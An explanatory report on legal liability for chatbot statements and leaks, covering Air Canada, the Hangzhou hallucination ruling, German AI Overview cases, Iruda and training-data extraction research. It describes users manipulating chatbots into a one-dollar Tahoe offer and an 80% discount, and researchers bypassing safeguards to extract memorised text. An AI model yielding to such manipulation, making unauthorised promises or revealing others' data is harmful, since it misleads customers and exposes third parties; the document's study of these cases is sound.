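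There is some evidence that the chatbot did use a language model. Mel Crocker, the airline's chief information officer, told the Globe and Mail in March 2023 that it was an AI "experiment". This need not contradict the later statement, because "AI" also covers older software that learns to recognise what a customer is asking and then picks a prepared reply. *Generative Information Retrieval Evaluation* treats the chatbot as a language model with retrieval because it gave both an answer and a supporting link, though the paper acknowledges that the technical details are not available. This is weak evidence, because a scripted reply can also include a link.

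It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented the 90-day rule. McMillan suggested that Air Canada may once have accepted applications after travel and failed to update an old script. The decision does not cover the policy's history. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which examines how insurers could reconstruct losses involving AI, notes that the public decision contains no record from the airline of the chatbot's instructions, its model or the version of the policy it used. Moffatt's screenshot was enough to prove what the chatbot had said, but only the airline could have shown why it gave that answer.

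### The case as precedent

The legal commentary *Can statements by client facing AI Chatbots bind their owners* notes that the ruling binds Air Canada and Moffatt, but other judges and tribunals do not have to follow it. Deneys adds that it may still persuade them. Its persuasive value is limited because no lawyer argued for Moffatt, the airline presented very little evidence, and less than C$1,000 was at stake. *Whose Responsibility Is It Anyway?* suggests that a larger claim might have brought out more evidence and a fuller legal argument. Arnold wanted to see how a superior court would rule in a case involving a large sum.

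Few lawyers have criticised the outcome. Ira Parghi, who specialises in information and AI law, told CTV News that the tribunal had used "good old-fashioned tort law" to reach the right result. Hoyle saw no difference between a chatbot that gives wrong answers and an FAQ page that shows wrong information because of a software error. Two law professors, Marina Pavlovic and Florian Martin-Bariteau, had already argued in a book chapter that such a result should be expected, according to the University of Ottawa's *Air Canada chatbot court case*.

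Lawyers disagree about how much the case adds to the law. McMillan's main lesson is that companies can be liable for "anything their chatbot says". That goes further than the decision, because Moffatt still had to show that the airline was careless and that relying on the answer was reasonable. Meghan Higgins of Pinsent Masons says the judgment applies only to this dispute, but she expects courts to look first to the business that offers a chatbot to consumers.

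The sceptics think the case adds little to the law. Hedley (2024), who started the academics' discussion, called it a "low-level decision" in which the problem was "only rather superficially analyzed". Sookman at first called the case a milestone, though one that extended the law only slightly. Courts had long held businesses responsible for what their programmed computers did. In 1972, for example, a US appeals court held an insurer to a renewal that its computer had issued. After reading that the chatbot did not use AI, Sookman added that, if so, the case offered "no insights" into how the law would treat AI chatbots.

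He is right about negligence, where the technology could change the outcome. An airline that leaves a false line in a script looks careless, because it could have read the whole script. With a language model, a court would have to decide how much testing counts as reasonable care, because the airline cannot read every answer the model might give. But Rivers's point that a company is responsible for everything on its website would apply just as well to a language model.

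The case was still attracting comment in late 2026. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) call it instructive for South Africa, where the law also recognises negligent misrepresentation. They think its reasoning could plausibly persuade South African courts, but say none has yet tested the point in a reported case involving an AI chatbot. They cite no later decision from any country that relies on the ruling, though a small-claims decision that did so could easily have gone unnoticed.

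## When a chatbot's promise binds the company

The tribunal compensated Moffatt for a careless false statement by Air Canada's chatbot, and did not treat the statement as a promise the airline had to keep. The difference affects how much a company pays. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot offers a customer 80% off a £1,000 sofa. If a court finds a contract, the shop must sell her the sofa for £200 or pay her about £800, the extra cost of buying one elsewhere. If the court finds only a careless misstatement, the shop owes her what she lost by believing the chatbot, which may be no more than the cost of a wasted trip.

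Consumer law on misleading practices offers another route. The details vary from country to country, but the main requirements are these:

| Legal route | What the claimant must show | What the claimant can get | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A definite offer and acceptance that the company appeared to stand behind, with each side giving something in exchange | The promised benefit or its value | An obvious mistake, a customer who knew the chatbot could not agree to this, or a clear notice that only staff can |
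| Careless misstatement | A false statement, a lack of care, reasonable reliance and a loss | Compensation for the loss | Reasonable care by the company, no reliance or no loss |
| Consumer law | A misleading statement by a business that could influence customers' decisions | Usually an order to stop, sometimes money | A true statement, or one too trivial to affect a purchase |

### Offer, acceptance and apparent authority

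In common-law countries such as England, Canada and the United States, courts ask how a reasonable person would have understood the company's words. Its private intentions matter much less, so a company can make a contract through its software without any employee knowing. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which most US states have adopted, a person can form a contract by dealing with an automated system.

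Whether the promise binds the company also depends on when the chatbot makes it. If the chatbot promises sixty days for returns before the customer buys the lamp, the promise can become part of the sale. If it makes the promise five weeks after the sale, she has already paid and gives nothing new in exchange, so she would usually need another legal ground to enforce it.

The customer must also show that the chatbot's promise counts as the shop's. A human sales assistant has actual authority to do what the shop has permitted. The assistant may also have apparent authority, which means that a business can be bound by someone it lets appear entitled to act for it. In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues for applying this rule to chatbots because the company's branding and the official customer-service role lead customers to trust them, and customers cannot tell which promises the company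 has authorised. Her argument is strongest for returns, refunds and delivery, which customer-service staff routinely handle, and weaker for an unusual discount on an expensive product, which a customer would expect a manager to approve.

Apparent authority has to come from the company's own conduct. A chatbot does not gain the authority to give discounts by claiming to have it, any more than a junior employee would.

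Agency law is also hard to apply to a chatbot because a legal agent is normally a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court that takes this view would ask whether the company itself made the offer through the chatbot. This hardly changes the customer's position, since she still has to show that a reasonable person would have taken the offer seriously.

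The wording of a disclaimer matters for the same reason. A customer who reads a general warning such as "Answers may contain mistakes" can still assume that the chatbot can grant a discount. If she reads "Only our sales team can agree a price" before ordering, she will struggle to show that the chatbot had apparent authority. Hinojosa would give standard disclaimers little weight because the company still presents the chatbot as its official channel. In Britain and the European Union, an unfair standard term does not bind a consumer.

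### The one-dollar Tahoe and the 80% discount

In December 2023, a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, had a chatbot on its website that ran on ChatGPT. Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer. He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV that costs more than $50,000, and said his maximum budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and called its reply a legally binding offer. Bakke posted screenshots of the conversation on X.

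No court ruled on the exchange, but Bakke would almost certainly have lost. He had dictated the words "legally binding", so he could not have mistaken them for the dealer's decision. No reasonable buyer would believe that a dealer meant to sell a new Tahoe for a dollar.

A chatbot's offer of a believable price would be a harder case. In *Donovan v. RRL Corp.* (2001), a California dealer had advertised a used Jaguar in a newspaper for $25,995 instead of the intended $37,995. The California Supreme Court held that the buyer, who did not know about the error, had a contract, but it let the dealer cancel because the mistake was honest and enforcing the price would have been unconscionable. A Californian dealer can therefore escape a large error even against an honest buyer, but that defence would probably fail if a chatbot took only $500 too much off a car. A buyer could also argue that a dealer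 who installs software known to make false statements accepts the risk of them, whereas the Jaguar dealer had only missed a misprint.

The British case is closer. The only source is an anonymous Reddit post from February 2026, retold by Hinojosa and apparently written by the owner of a small business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the shop's chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. At 80%, the chatbot produced a coupon code. The ordering system did not accept the code, so the customer paid a deposit on an order of more than £8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid. The £8,000 could be the price before or after the discount; if before, the customer expected to pay about £1,600.

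This customer has better arguments than Bakke. Shops sometimes sell goods at 80% off, the chatbot issued a code as in a real promotion, and the business took a deposit. Under English law, a customer's online order is usually an offer that the shop can still refuse, but taking a deposit may count as accepting it.

The shop would still probably win. English courts do not let buyers take advantage of a price they knew, or must have known, was a mistake. In *Hartog v Colin & Shields* (1939), a seller quoted hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, which cut the price to about a third. The court found that the buyer must have noticed the mistake, and it refused to enforce the sale. The discount customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot and watched its offer rise, and the ordering system then rejected the code. An honest customer who received the same code in reply to a single question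 would have a much stronger claim. The persuasion is therefore the most important fact in the case, and the only evidence for it is the post.

The law of mistake is also hard to apply to automated systems, because a mistake in contract law is a mistaken belief, and software has no knowledge or beliefs. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading programs had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate, and the exchange reversed the trades. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known when writing the trading software, found no knowledge of a mistake, and held the exchange liable. So a wildly wrong price does not always release a company. The majority's approach would not help Bakke or the discount customer, however, because each dealt with the chatbot personally and knew what it was offering.

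### Careless misstatement and consumer law

Bakke's case and the British customer's don't fit careless misstatement any better. Bakke paid nothing, and the British customer got the deposit back. Both had also extracted the statements themselves, so it is hard for them to claim that they were misled. The strongest claims for careless misstatement come from customers who, like Moffatt, asked an ordinary question, believed the answer and spent money because of it.

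Consumer law can apply to a chatbot's false answer even if no customer has lost anything. On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled against Aesthetify GmbH, which offers beauty treatments such as Botox injections. According to Eckert's *Liability for AI* (2026), the chatbot on the company's website booked appointments and answered questions. When asked about the two managing directors, it described them as specialists in "plastic and aesthetic surgery" and in "aesthetic medicine", titles that neither doctor held. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) identifies the claimant as a consumer association, which sought an order to stop the false claims about the directors.

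The company argued that the chatbot was a third party. The court rejected this, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). It treated the answers as the company's own conduct, as Härting's *A chatbot gone astray* puts it, so a misleading answer was itself a breach of competition law by the company. The association did not have to find a patient who had chosen the clinic because of the false titles, but it obtained only an order, without compensation.

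DLA Piper sees the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as signs that judges will apply the same standards to chatbots as to ordinary web pages. The comparison is easy in these cases because each chatbot answered questions about its deployer's business. But the Hamm judgment is not final, because the court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court.

Other countries have similar rules. South Africa's Consumer Protection Act, for instance, also prohibits misleading representations to consumers, as Durman and colleagues note.

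### The Hangzhou ruling on a 100,000-yuan promise

A Chinese court has directly considered whether a language model's promise bound the company behind it. *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026) gives the fullest account. On 29 June 2025 a man used a general-purpose chatbot app to ask about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he corrected it, the chatbot replied that the campus was real and offered to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. After he supplied information from the university's website, its reply acknowledged the error and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

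He sued the company that developed and ran the app for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed. Ivy Liang of the law firm Gowling WLG dates the ruling to January 2026, but CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026) places it in December 2025 and cites a court announcement of 29 December, so the earlier date is more likely. The court had not published the judgment by February 2026, and accounts of its reasoning rely on what the court and the press released.

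The court gave four reasons why the promise did not bind the company:

- Under Chinese law an AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as a company's agent, representative or messenger.
- The company had not used the chatbot to set or convey an intention to pay compensation.
- Given how people generally understand such systems and do business, the user could not reasonably rely on a randomly generated promise.
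- The company had never indicated that it would be bound by what the chatbot wrote.

The first reason would apply to any chatbot, but the others depend on the facts and would help a shop less. A furniture shop uses its chatbot to convey its returns policy, and customers commonly rely on what a shop tells them about returns. Liang concludes that AI providers "are not bound by hallucinated promises". That is fair for general-purpose chatbots, but too broad if it includes a shop's chatbot answering questions about the shop.

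The user also argued that the false information had harmed him. Under China's rules for defective products, a manufacturer can be liable even if it was careful. The court treated the chatbot as a service, which those rules do not cover, so the user had to prove that the company was at fault.

To decide this, the court set out duties of varying strictness. A provider must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits. It must tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, and warn them immediately when serious interests are at stake. It must also use industry-standard technical measures to improve accuracy. CTILS adds that the court expects more of providers in healthcare, psychological counselling and emotional companionship.

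The company met these duties. It had placed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it used retrieval to improve its answers. The user said he had missed a chance to apply and had spent money checking the information, but he produced no evidence of either. The court also found that the invented campus had not affected his decisions about where to apply. He would therefore have lost even if the company had been careless.

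### Google's AI Overviews in the German courts

Google places an AI Overview, a summary written by a language model, above many search results. On 20 January 2026 someone searched for the German publisher Verlagshaus24 together with the word "Betrugsmasche" (scam), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The overview began with "Yes" and described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, including subscription traps. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and one source it cited, a law firm's article, did not mention the publisher.

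The publisher and a related company complained by email on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address and told them to use an online form, which they filled in. On 24 February, Google asked for more information. They then applied to the Munich Regional Court for an interim injunction and largely won. The official text of the ruling, LG München I (2026), is dated 28 May, although Connor (2026) reported it as new on 12 June in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*.

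The court treated the overview as Google's own statement. The overview answered the question in its own words, arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Above all, it made claims that none of the linked pages contained. Google had introduced the system and controlled its algorithms, so it was responsible for the result.

Google relied on earlier rulings that a search engine operator has to act on other people's content only after someone reports an obvious violation, partly because people need search engines to use the internet. The Munich judges replied that people can find what they need through the links alone, and that Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the owners of those pages. Even if Google had to check only after a complaint, it had received complaints and had not checked.

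Google also argued that users can follow the links and that they know not to trust AI blindly. The court compared the overview to a newspaper's front page. A publisher is responsible for a false headline even if the article inside corrects it, because many people read only the headline. The overview was complete in itself and contained no hint that it might be unreliable.

The ruling bars Google from repeating the listed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, but awards no damages. SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026) explains that removing one faulty overview was not enough because the system might generate similar text again. Google announced an appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026). No decision on the appeal appears to have been published by early December 2026.

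A second court has since followed Munich. Pfitzer (2026), in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*, describes a doctor whose name produced a false answer in AI Mode, a part of Google's search that writes longer replies. The answer attributed to him another professor's criminal conviction and suspension from work. He complained on 28 August 2026, but Google declined to act, even after a lawyer's letter in September. The Aachen Regional Court issued an injunction on 24 September.

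The Aachen judges thought that Google could easily have checked the answer by putting the doctor's objections to its own AI, which would have identified the error. This is a poor test because language models tend to agree with people who challenge them, so they might also withdraw a true statement. Comparing the answer with its sources, as the Munich court suggested, is more reliable.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German rulings, including decisions from Hamburg and Frankfurt, as converging. The Hamburg court did apply personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The Frankfurt case from September 2025 fits less well. According to heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI*, doctors challenged a health-related AI Overview under competition law and lost, and the court left open whether the text was Google's own statement.

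A Berlin court reached the opposite result on 1 June 2026, four days after the Munich judgment. A perfume brand had objected to AI Overviews that named cheaper "scent twins" of its products. SKW Schwarz reports that the court treated these texts as a search format, not as Google's own commercial communication. Each statement was linked to a matching search result, whereas the Munich overview contained accusations that were not in the search results. The Berlin case also concerned trademark law, under which a company infringes a mark only if it uses the mark to promote its own goods or services, and Google does not sell perfume.

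### Why Google lost and the Chinese company won

The claimants in Munich and Hangzhou asked for different things, so the rulings are less contradictory than they look. The publishers in Munich wanted Google to stop, which a German court can order without finding fault, just as it can order a neighbour to stop a leak he did not cause through carelessness. The user in Hangzhou wanted compensation, so he had to prove fault and loss. German law generally requires fault for damages of this kind too, so the Munich ruling does not establish that Google would have to compensate the publishers.

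The harm was also different. German law protects a company's reputation as a right in itself, so a false accusation of fraud was enough. The Hangzhou user claimed only a financial disadvantage. The court noted that this did not involve a right such as property or reputation, so he had to show that the company had breached a duty.

Warnings could help the Hangzhou company but not Google. The Hangzhou user had accepted the app's terms and could see its notices. The publishers had not chosen to rely on Google's answer. They were harmed because other people might believe it, and a warning protects them only if those readers take it seriously. The publishers had also complained to Google, whereas accounts of the Hangzhou case say the user argued with the chatbot but mention no complaint to the company before he sued.

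A company can be responsible for publishing a false statement that it never meant to make, but when the statement is a promise, a court asks whether a reasonable person would have understood that the company was committing itself. If a Google overview had promised the publishers €10,000, a German court would probably have rejected the claim, as the Hangzhou court did, because a reasonable person wouldn't expect a search engine to offer compensation in its results.

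### Should a chatbot count as its deployer's agent?

Security expert Schneier and data scientist Sanders (2026) argue for a simpler rule in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* They say an AI agent is the agent of whoever deploys it, and the law should treat it that way. A company would be liable for errors in summaries by its human writers, and a contract signed by its human agent would bind it. If using AI removed this responsibility, companies would have a reason to replace careful employees with unreliable software. They also think it makes no sense for a company to honour a chatbot's statements when it likes them and disown them when it doesn't.

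The argument about incentives is strong, but the comparison with employees supports less than it may seem, because a human agent binds a company only within the agent's actual or apparent authority. If a salesperson had agreed to sell Bakke a Tahoe for a dollar, the dealer could have refused to hand it over. Treating chatbots as agents would prevent companies from claiming that a chatbot is a separate party, but courts would still have to consider mistake, reliance and bad faith.

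The rule would matter more in negligence claims. An employer usually has to pay for an employee's negligence even if it trained and supervised the employee well. If the same applied to chatbots, a customer would not have to prove that the company had tested its software badly. A court would have to decide what counts as negligence by a program, perhaps by asking whether a competent employee would have given the same answer.

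In September 2026 the Ninth Circuit, an American appeals court, ruled that when an AI agent enters a password-protected website, the person who directed it is responsible, according to PYMNTS's *Ninth Circuit Rules AI Agents Act on Behalf of Users, Not Developers* (2026). The ruling fits the view that an AI system acts for whoever uses it. But the case was about access to a website, and it does not settle whether a shop must honour a discount its chatbot promises.

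Schneier and Sanders accept that liability may make some AI services, such as AI lawyers and doctors, unprofitable. They say the law need not accommodate systems that are "fundamentally untrustworthy". They estimate that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, by applying an error rate of about 10% to more than five trillion searches a year. That figure is too high, because not every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are harmless, as they acknowledge, but some are serious. The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing in Ontario after a Google summary falsely identified him as a sex offender.

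The Hangzhou court argued against strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. It reasoned that a general-purpose chatbot has no fixed use and no practical quality standard to inspect it against. False information is not usually dangerous in the way explosives are. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control each answer, and too heavy a burden could hold back the industry. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, added that a fault-based rule lets courts raise the standard of care as the technology improves.

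Some of these reasons carry less weight for a shop. Its chatbot has a narrow purpose, and the shop can test it against its own returns policy. The shop can also block the chatbot from issuing discount codes or send such requests to an employee. Hinojosa answers the concern about innovation by arguing that the law should not subsidise innovation that works only by shifting costs to consumers. Neither side has offered much evidence of how liability would affect the industry. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but the judges noted that it had done nothing to substantiate this.

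A fault rule can still protect customers if the company has to explain what precautions it took. The Hangzhou company won after showing the court its warnings and technical safeguards, while Air Canada offered no such evidence and lost.

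## Personal data revealed in a chatbot's answers

A chatbot can also do harm with a true answer if it reveals one person's private information to another. It may reuse sentences from other people's conversations, as the South Korean chatbot Iruda did, or repeat a passage that its language model memorised in training. It may also show one customer's record to another because the company relied on the model, rather than the database, to restrict access. Attackers can also place text in a conversation or a document that makes the chatbot reveal data it has access to.

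### Iruda's borrowed sentences

Scatter Lab, a startup in Seoul, launched Iruda on 23 December 2020. The chatbot, also known in English as Lee Luda, played a 20-year-old student who chatted with people on Facebook Messenger. It is the best-documented case of a chatbot revealing personal data in its replies, although it was a companion and did not answer for a business. Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reports about 320,000 users by early January, 85% of them teenagers. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* reports more than 750,000 within a month of the launch.

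The data used to develop Iruda came from two other Scatter Lab apps, Science of Love and Textat. Users gave these apps their private conversations from KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging service, and Science of Love analysed them to offer dating advice. South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, later found that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion lines from some 600,000 users to develop Iruda. The conversations also included messages from the people those users were talking to, who may never have used either app.

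Scatter Lab trained Iruda's model on all the messages to teach it which reply suits which message. It also copied about 100 million lines by women in their twenties from the messages into a database. To answer a user, the software selected one of these lines and sent it. As with a rule-based chatbot, people had written Iruda's answers in advance, but in messages to friends and partners.

This design could expose personal data. If a user asked Iruda where it lived, it might reply with a line that a real woman had once sent in answer to the same question, possibly with her address in it. In January 2021, users of Science of Love complained that their conversations had leaked. Choi writes that real names, bank account numbers and the names of account holders had reportedly appeared unaltered. Kang also mentions phone numbers and addresses in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class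 Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*.

These press accounts rest on what users said they had seen, but the regulator's findings support them. The regulator found that Iruda's replies were real messages and that Scatter Lab had trained the model without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in those messages. The company had told users that all its training data was "de-identified". The regulator's version is more credible because the regulator had investigated for about 100 days and Scatter Lab was defending itself.

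Iruda also made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. The Guardian reported in January 2021 that the chatbot had told a user it hated lesbians. The reply database probably explains these remarks. Some of its 100 million lines must have expressed prejudice, and the software chose lines by how well they fitted the conversation. Even a harmless line, such as "I can't stand them" written about mushrooms, could become hostile in reply to a question about a minority. Nobody has published a match between a particular remark and its original line, so this explanation is less certain for any single reply than for the overall pattern.

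A hashtag campaign demanded that Scatter Lab stop the service, and the company suspended Iruda about 20 days after the launch.

### The penalty and the damages

On 28 April 2021, the regulator ordered Scatter Lab to pay 103.3 million won, then about $92,900, for eight violations of the Personal Information Protection Act. It was the first time the regulator had punished an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal data. The most detailed account is Jo's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*.

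The main dispute was about consent. The privacy policies of both apps mentioned "new service development", and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement. The regulator answered that people seeking dating advice could not tell from those words that their messages would be used to build a chatbot. It concluded that the company had used the data beyond the purpose for which it was collected. Experts disagreed over the case, and the regulator consulted companies, lawyers, academics and civic groups before deciding.

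Other violations concerned the dating apps more than Iruda. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 (200,000 of them, according to Verdict) without a guardian's consent. It had also processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent and kept the data of people who had closed their accounts.

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab also had AI models and 1,431 lines of conversation posted on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The lines included 22 first names, 34 places down to the neighbourhood, and details of people's gender and whether they were friends or lovers. They contained no surnames, but the regulator still found information that could identify particular people. Somebody who knows a couple in a given neighbourhood may recognise them from a first name alone.

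The penalty came to about 170 won, or 15 US cents, for each person whose conversations the company had used. Some of them also sued, and by 21 January 2021, 286 people had signed up for a joint lawsuit. Scatter Lab planned to destroy the model and the reply database once the regulator had finished, which would have protected people's privacy but removed the evidence. The claimants therefore asked a court to preserve the reply database and the original collection.

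On 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the claimants between 100,000 and 400,000 won each, about $73 to $290. According to Hogan Lovells' summary of the ruling, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab (Seoul Eastern District Court’s Civil Division)*, the court found that Scatter Lab had not obtained clear, meaningful consent. It rejected the company's defences that it had sufficiently pseudonymised the data and that training the chatbot was "scientific research".

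Pseudonymising data means removing or replacing identifying details so that nobody can tell whom it concerns without further information. Min explains in *Pseudonymization as a gateway to AI data use* that Korean law allows companies to use such data without consent for statistics, scientific research and public-interest records. A company whose data still identifies people therefore cannot rely on the research exemption, even if its work is scientific.

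Hogan Lovells does not give the court's reasons for rejecting the defences, but the regulator's 2021 findings show that the defences were weak. Scatter Lab had left names and phone numbers in the training data. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), the regulator also objected that the company shared the messages in the reply database without pseudonymising them. Training a model may count as research, but it is hard to describe sending people's messages to hundreds of thousands of strangers as research.

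Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). Hogan Lovells lists the case as still under appeal, and no outcome appears to be public. The sums at stake are small. If 300 people each received the maximum award of 400,000 won, Scatter Lab would owe 120 million won, not much more than the regulator's penalty. Paying the lowest award of 100,000 won to all 600,000 users would total 60 billion won, about $44 million, but most of them did not sue. The appeal matters more for other AI developers in South Korea, because the regulator issued revised guidelines on pseudonymised data in March 2026 and companies increasingly rely on the exemption for such data to use it without consent.

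### Passages memorised in training

A language model can repeat other people's sentences without a reply database, because it may have memorised some of its training text. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, to make each passage in that text more probable. The model does not keep a copy of each document, but some passages become so probable that, given the opening words, it continues with the exact original text. If the passage comes from somebody's contact page, the continuation may be a real phone number.

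*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) showed that a language model can reveal personal data from its training documents. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of texts with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, picked out 1,800 that looked memorised and confirmed that 604 were. Of these, 46 contained the names of people who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals. Some of the memorised passages had appeared in only one training document. Because the researchers checked only texts that looked memorised, their figures do not measure how often the model reveals personal data.

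In a later paper, *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini and colleagues found that larger models memorise more of their training text, and that a model is more likely to repeat a passage that occurred many times in that text.

Training ChatGPT to behave as a helpful assistant made memorised text harder to extract but did not remove it from the model. Developers had hoped that such training would also stop models from reciting their training text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of ChatGPT's training text for about $200 in fees. About 17% of the outputs they checked contained memorised personal information. They got these results by making the chatbot depart from its usual behaviour, so an ordinary customer would see far less.

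Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits of information per parameter. A model with a billion parameters could therefore memorise about 450 megabytes, a tiny fraction of the text that developers now use for training. As a result, a model retains little of a typical passage, but more of passages that are unusual or appear many times.

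Famous books are the clearest exceptions. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four commercial models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced about 96% of it almost word for word after the researchers bypassed its safeguards, while GPT-4.1 reproduced about 4%. The experiment shows that commercial models released in 2025 could store long passages, and that their developers' safeguards differed greatly. However, developers have since released newer models, and the recovery of a bestseller quoted on countless websites is weak evidence of whether a model would reveal a phone number that appears on one page.

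Memorisation is a smaller danger for a shop's customers than these results might suggest. The furniture shop pays for access to a general-purpose model whose developer never had the shop's order records, so the model cannot have memorised them. The risk grows if the shop or its vendor trains a model further on old support conversations, which are full of names, addresses and complaints. Some training methods limit how much any one passage can influence a model. Google used one for VaultGemma, a small model it released in 2025, and detected no memorisation in its tests, but the model performed only about as well as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier.

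No customer-service chatbot is publicly known to have revealed a customer's data through memorisation. Such a leak would be hard to prove, because an outsider would have to find the passage in training text that the developer keeps secret. A model can also produce real personal data by chance. In June 2025 the Guardian reported that WhatsApp's AI assistant had given a man a stranger's mobile number when he asked for the helpline of the rail company TransPennine Express. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, said that the number was publicly available and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. The model may have memorised the number from a website, or it may have started the helpline's number correctly and produced the rest by chance.

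### Records fetched for the wrong customer

A shop can connect its chatbot to its order records in a safe or an unsafe way.

In the safe design, the customer logs in and the shop's server records which account is hers. When the model requests an order, the server adds her account number to the request, and the database returns only orders from that account. The model can still misread her question or request the wrong order, but it cannot reveal other customers' data because it never receives any.

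In the unsafe design, the chatbot has access to every customer's orders, and the model fills in the order number or name itself. The only protection is an instruction in the system prompt, such as "Discuss an order only with the person who placed it", so the model has to infer from the conversation who is asking. It may mix up two customers called Maria Silva or get one digit of an order number wrong. It may also accept a man's claim that he is asking on behalf of his wife. The claim could be true, or he could be a violent former husband who wants her new address. A trained employee would ask for proof, and a model often will too, but the instruction does not guarantee that it will refuse.

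Salesforce, which sells customer-service software, has tested how well language models protect such data. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang et al., 2025) connected models to a simulated company with artificial customer records. Some requests asked for confidential information, including other customers' private data, which the models should have refused to give. By default, they almost never refused. Explicit instructions made them refuse more often, but often made them worse at their ordinary tasks. Newer models may well do better, but even a 99% refusal rate would be a poor substitute for a check in the database, because a large retailer's chatbot may handle thousands of such requests a day.

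The shop can make this mistake without noticing. A chatbot with full access passes every test in which customers ask about their own orders. The fault appears only when somebody asks about another person's order, so the shop has to test that case too.

There appears to be no well-documented public case in which a company's support chatbot showed one customer another's record because the model had chosen the wrong one. Companies have little reason to publish such errors, and a customer who sees a stranger's address cannot tell what caused it. The log would usually show the cause. If the model requested the wrong account, the company had let the model choose which account to request. If the model requested the right account but received the wrong record, the company's own code was at fault. If the address was in the answer but not in anything the model received, the model had either memorised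 it or made it up.

When companies have explained why users saw strangers' data, the cause has often been a fault outside the model. In March 2023, for example, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations, and OpenAI traced this to a bug in the software that stored and delivered them.

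## Conversations exposed by the systems around the chatbot

The largest known chatbot leaks came from mistakes in the software that stores or delivers conversations. Such a mistake can expose every conversation at once, whereas a chatbot that looks up the wrong customer's record usually reveals one person's data at a time. Most of these leaks involved faults that any website could have, such as a database without a password.

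### Databases left open

Sears Home Services, an American appliance-repair company, used an AI assistant called Samantha to talk to customers by chat and phone and to book repairs. The three open databases that Fowler found contained its records from 2024 to 2026. The records were unencrypted, so anyone with a web browser could read them.

The databases held 2,116,011 text files from chats, 207,381 scheduling logs and 1,442,577 recordings of phone calls with their transcripts. These add up to about 3.77 million records, which Fowler gives as 3.7 million. Other accounts count the calls twice. For example, the law firm Berman Tabacco lists 3.7 million chat logs and another 1.4 million audio files on its page *Sears Home Services*. The number of customers is unknown, because one conversation can produce several files and one file can hold many conversations, as with a spreadsheet that contained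 54,359 complete chats.

When some callers did not hang up properly, the system kept recording for up to four hours and captured conversations unrelated to repairs. A password would have kept outsiders away from these recordings, but the company had no reason to make them.

Fowler alerted the parent company, Transformco, and the databases were offline the next day. The company told him it had forwarded his message to the person who manages Samantha, but that person never replied. There is no evidence that anyone misused the data.

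A similar mistake at 302.ai, which gives its clients access to language models from many developers, exposed the customers of several businesses. Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026) reports that researchers at the news site Cybernews found 17.6 million of the company's files in publicly accessible cloud storage. Most of the volume was images, video and audio. More than 144,000 files, under 1% of the total, were chat logs, and some included home addresses and dates of birth that users had probably typed in themselves.

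The logs included customers' conversations with the support chatbot of a well-known sex doll manufacturer. These customers may never have heard of 302.ai. The company took the files offline after Cybernews contacted it. The researchers thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no sign that criminals had copied anything.

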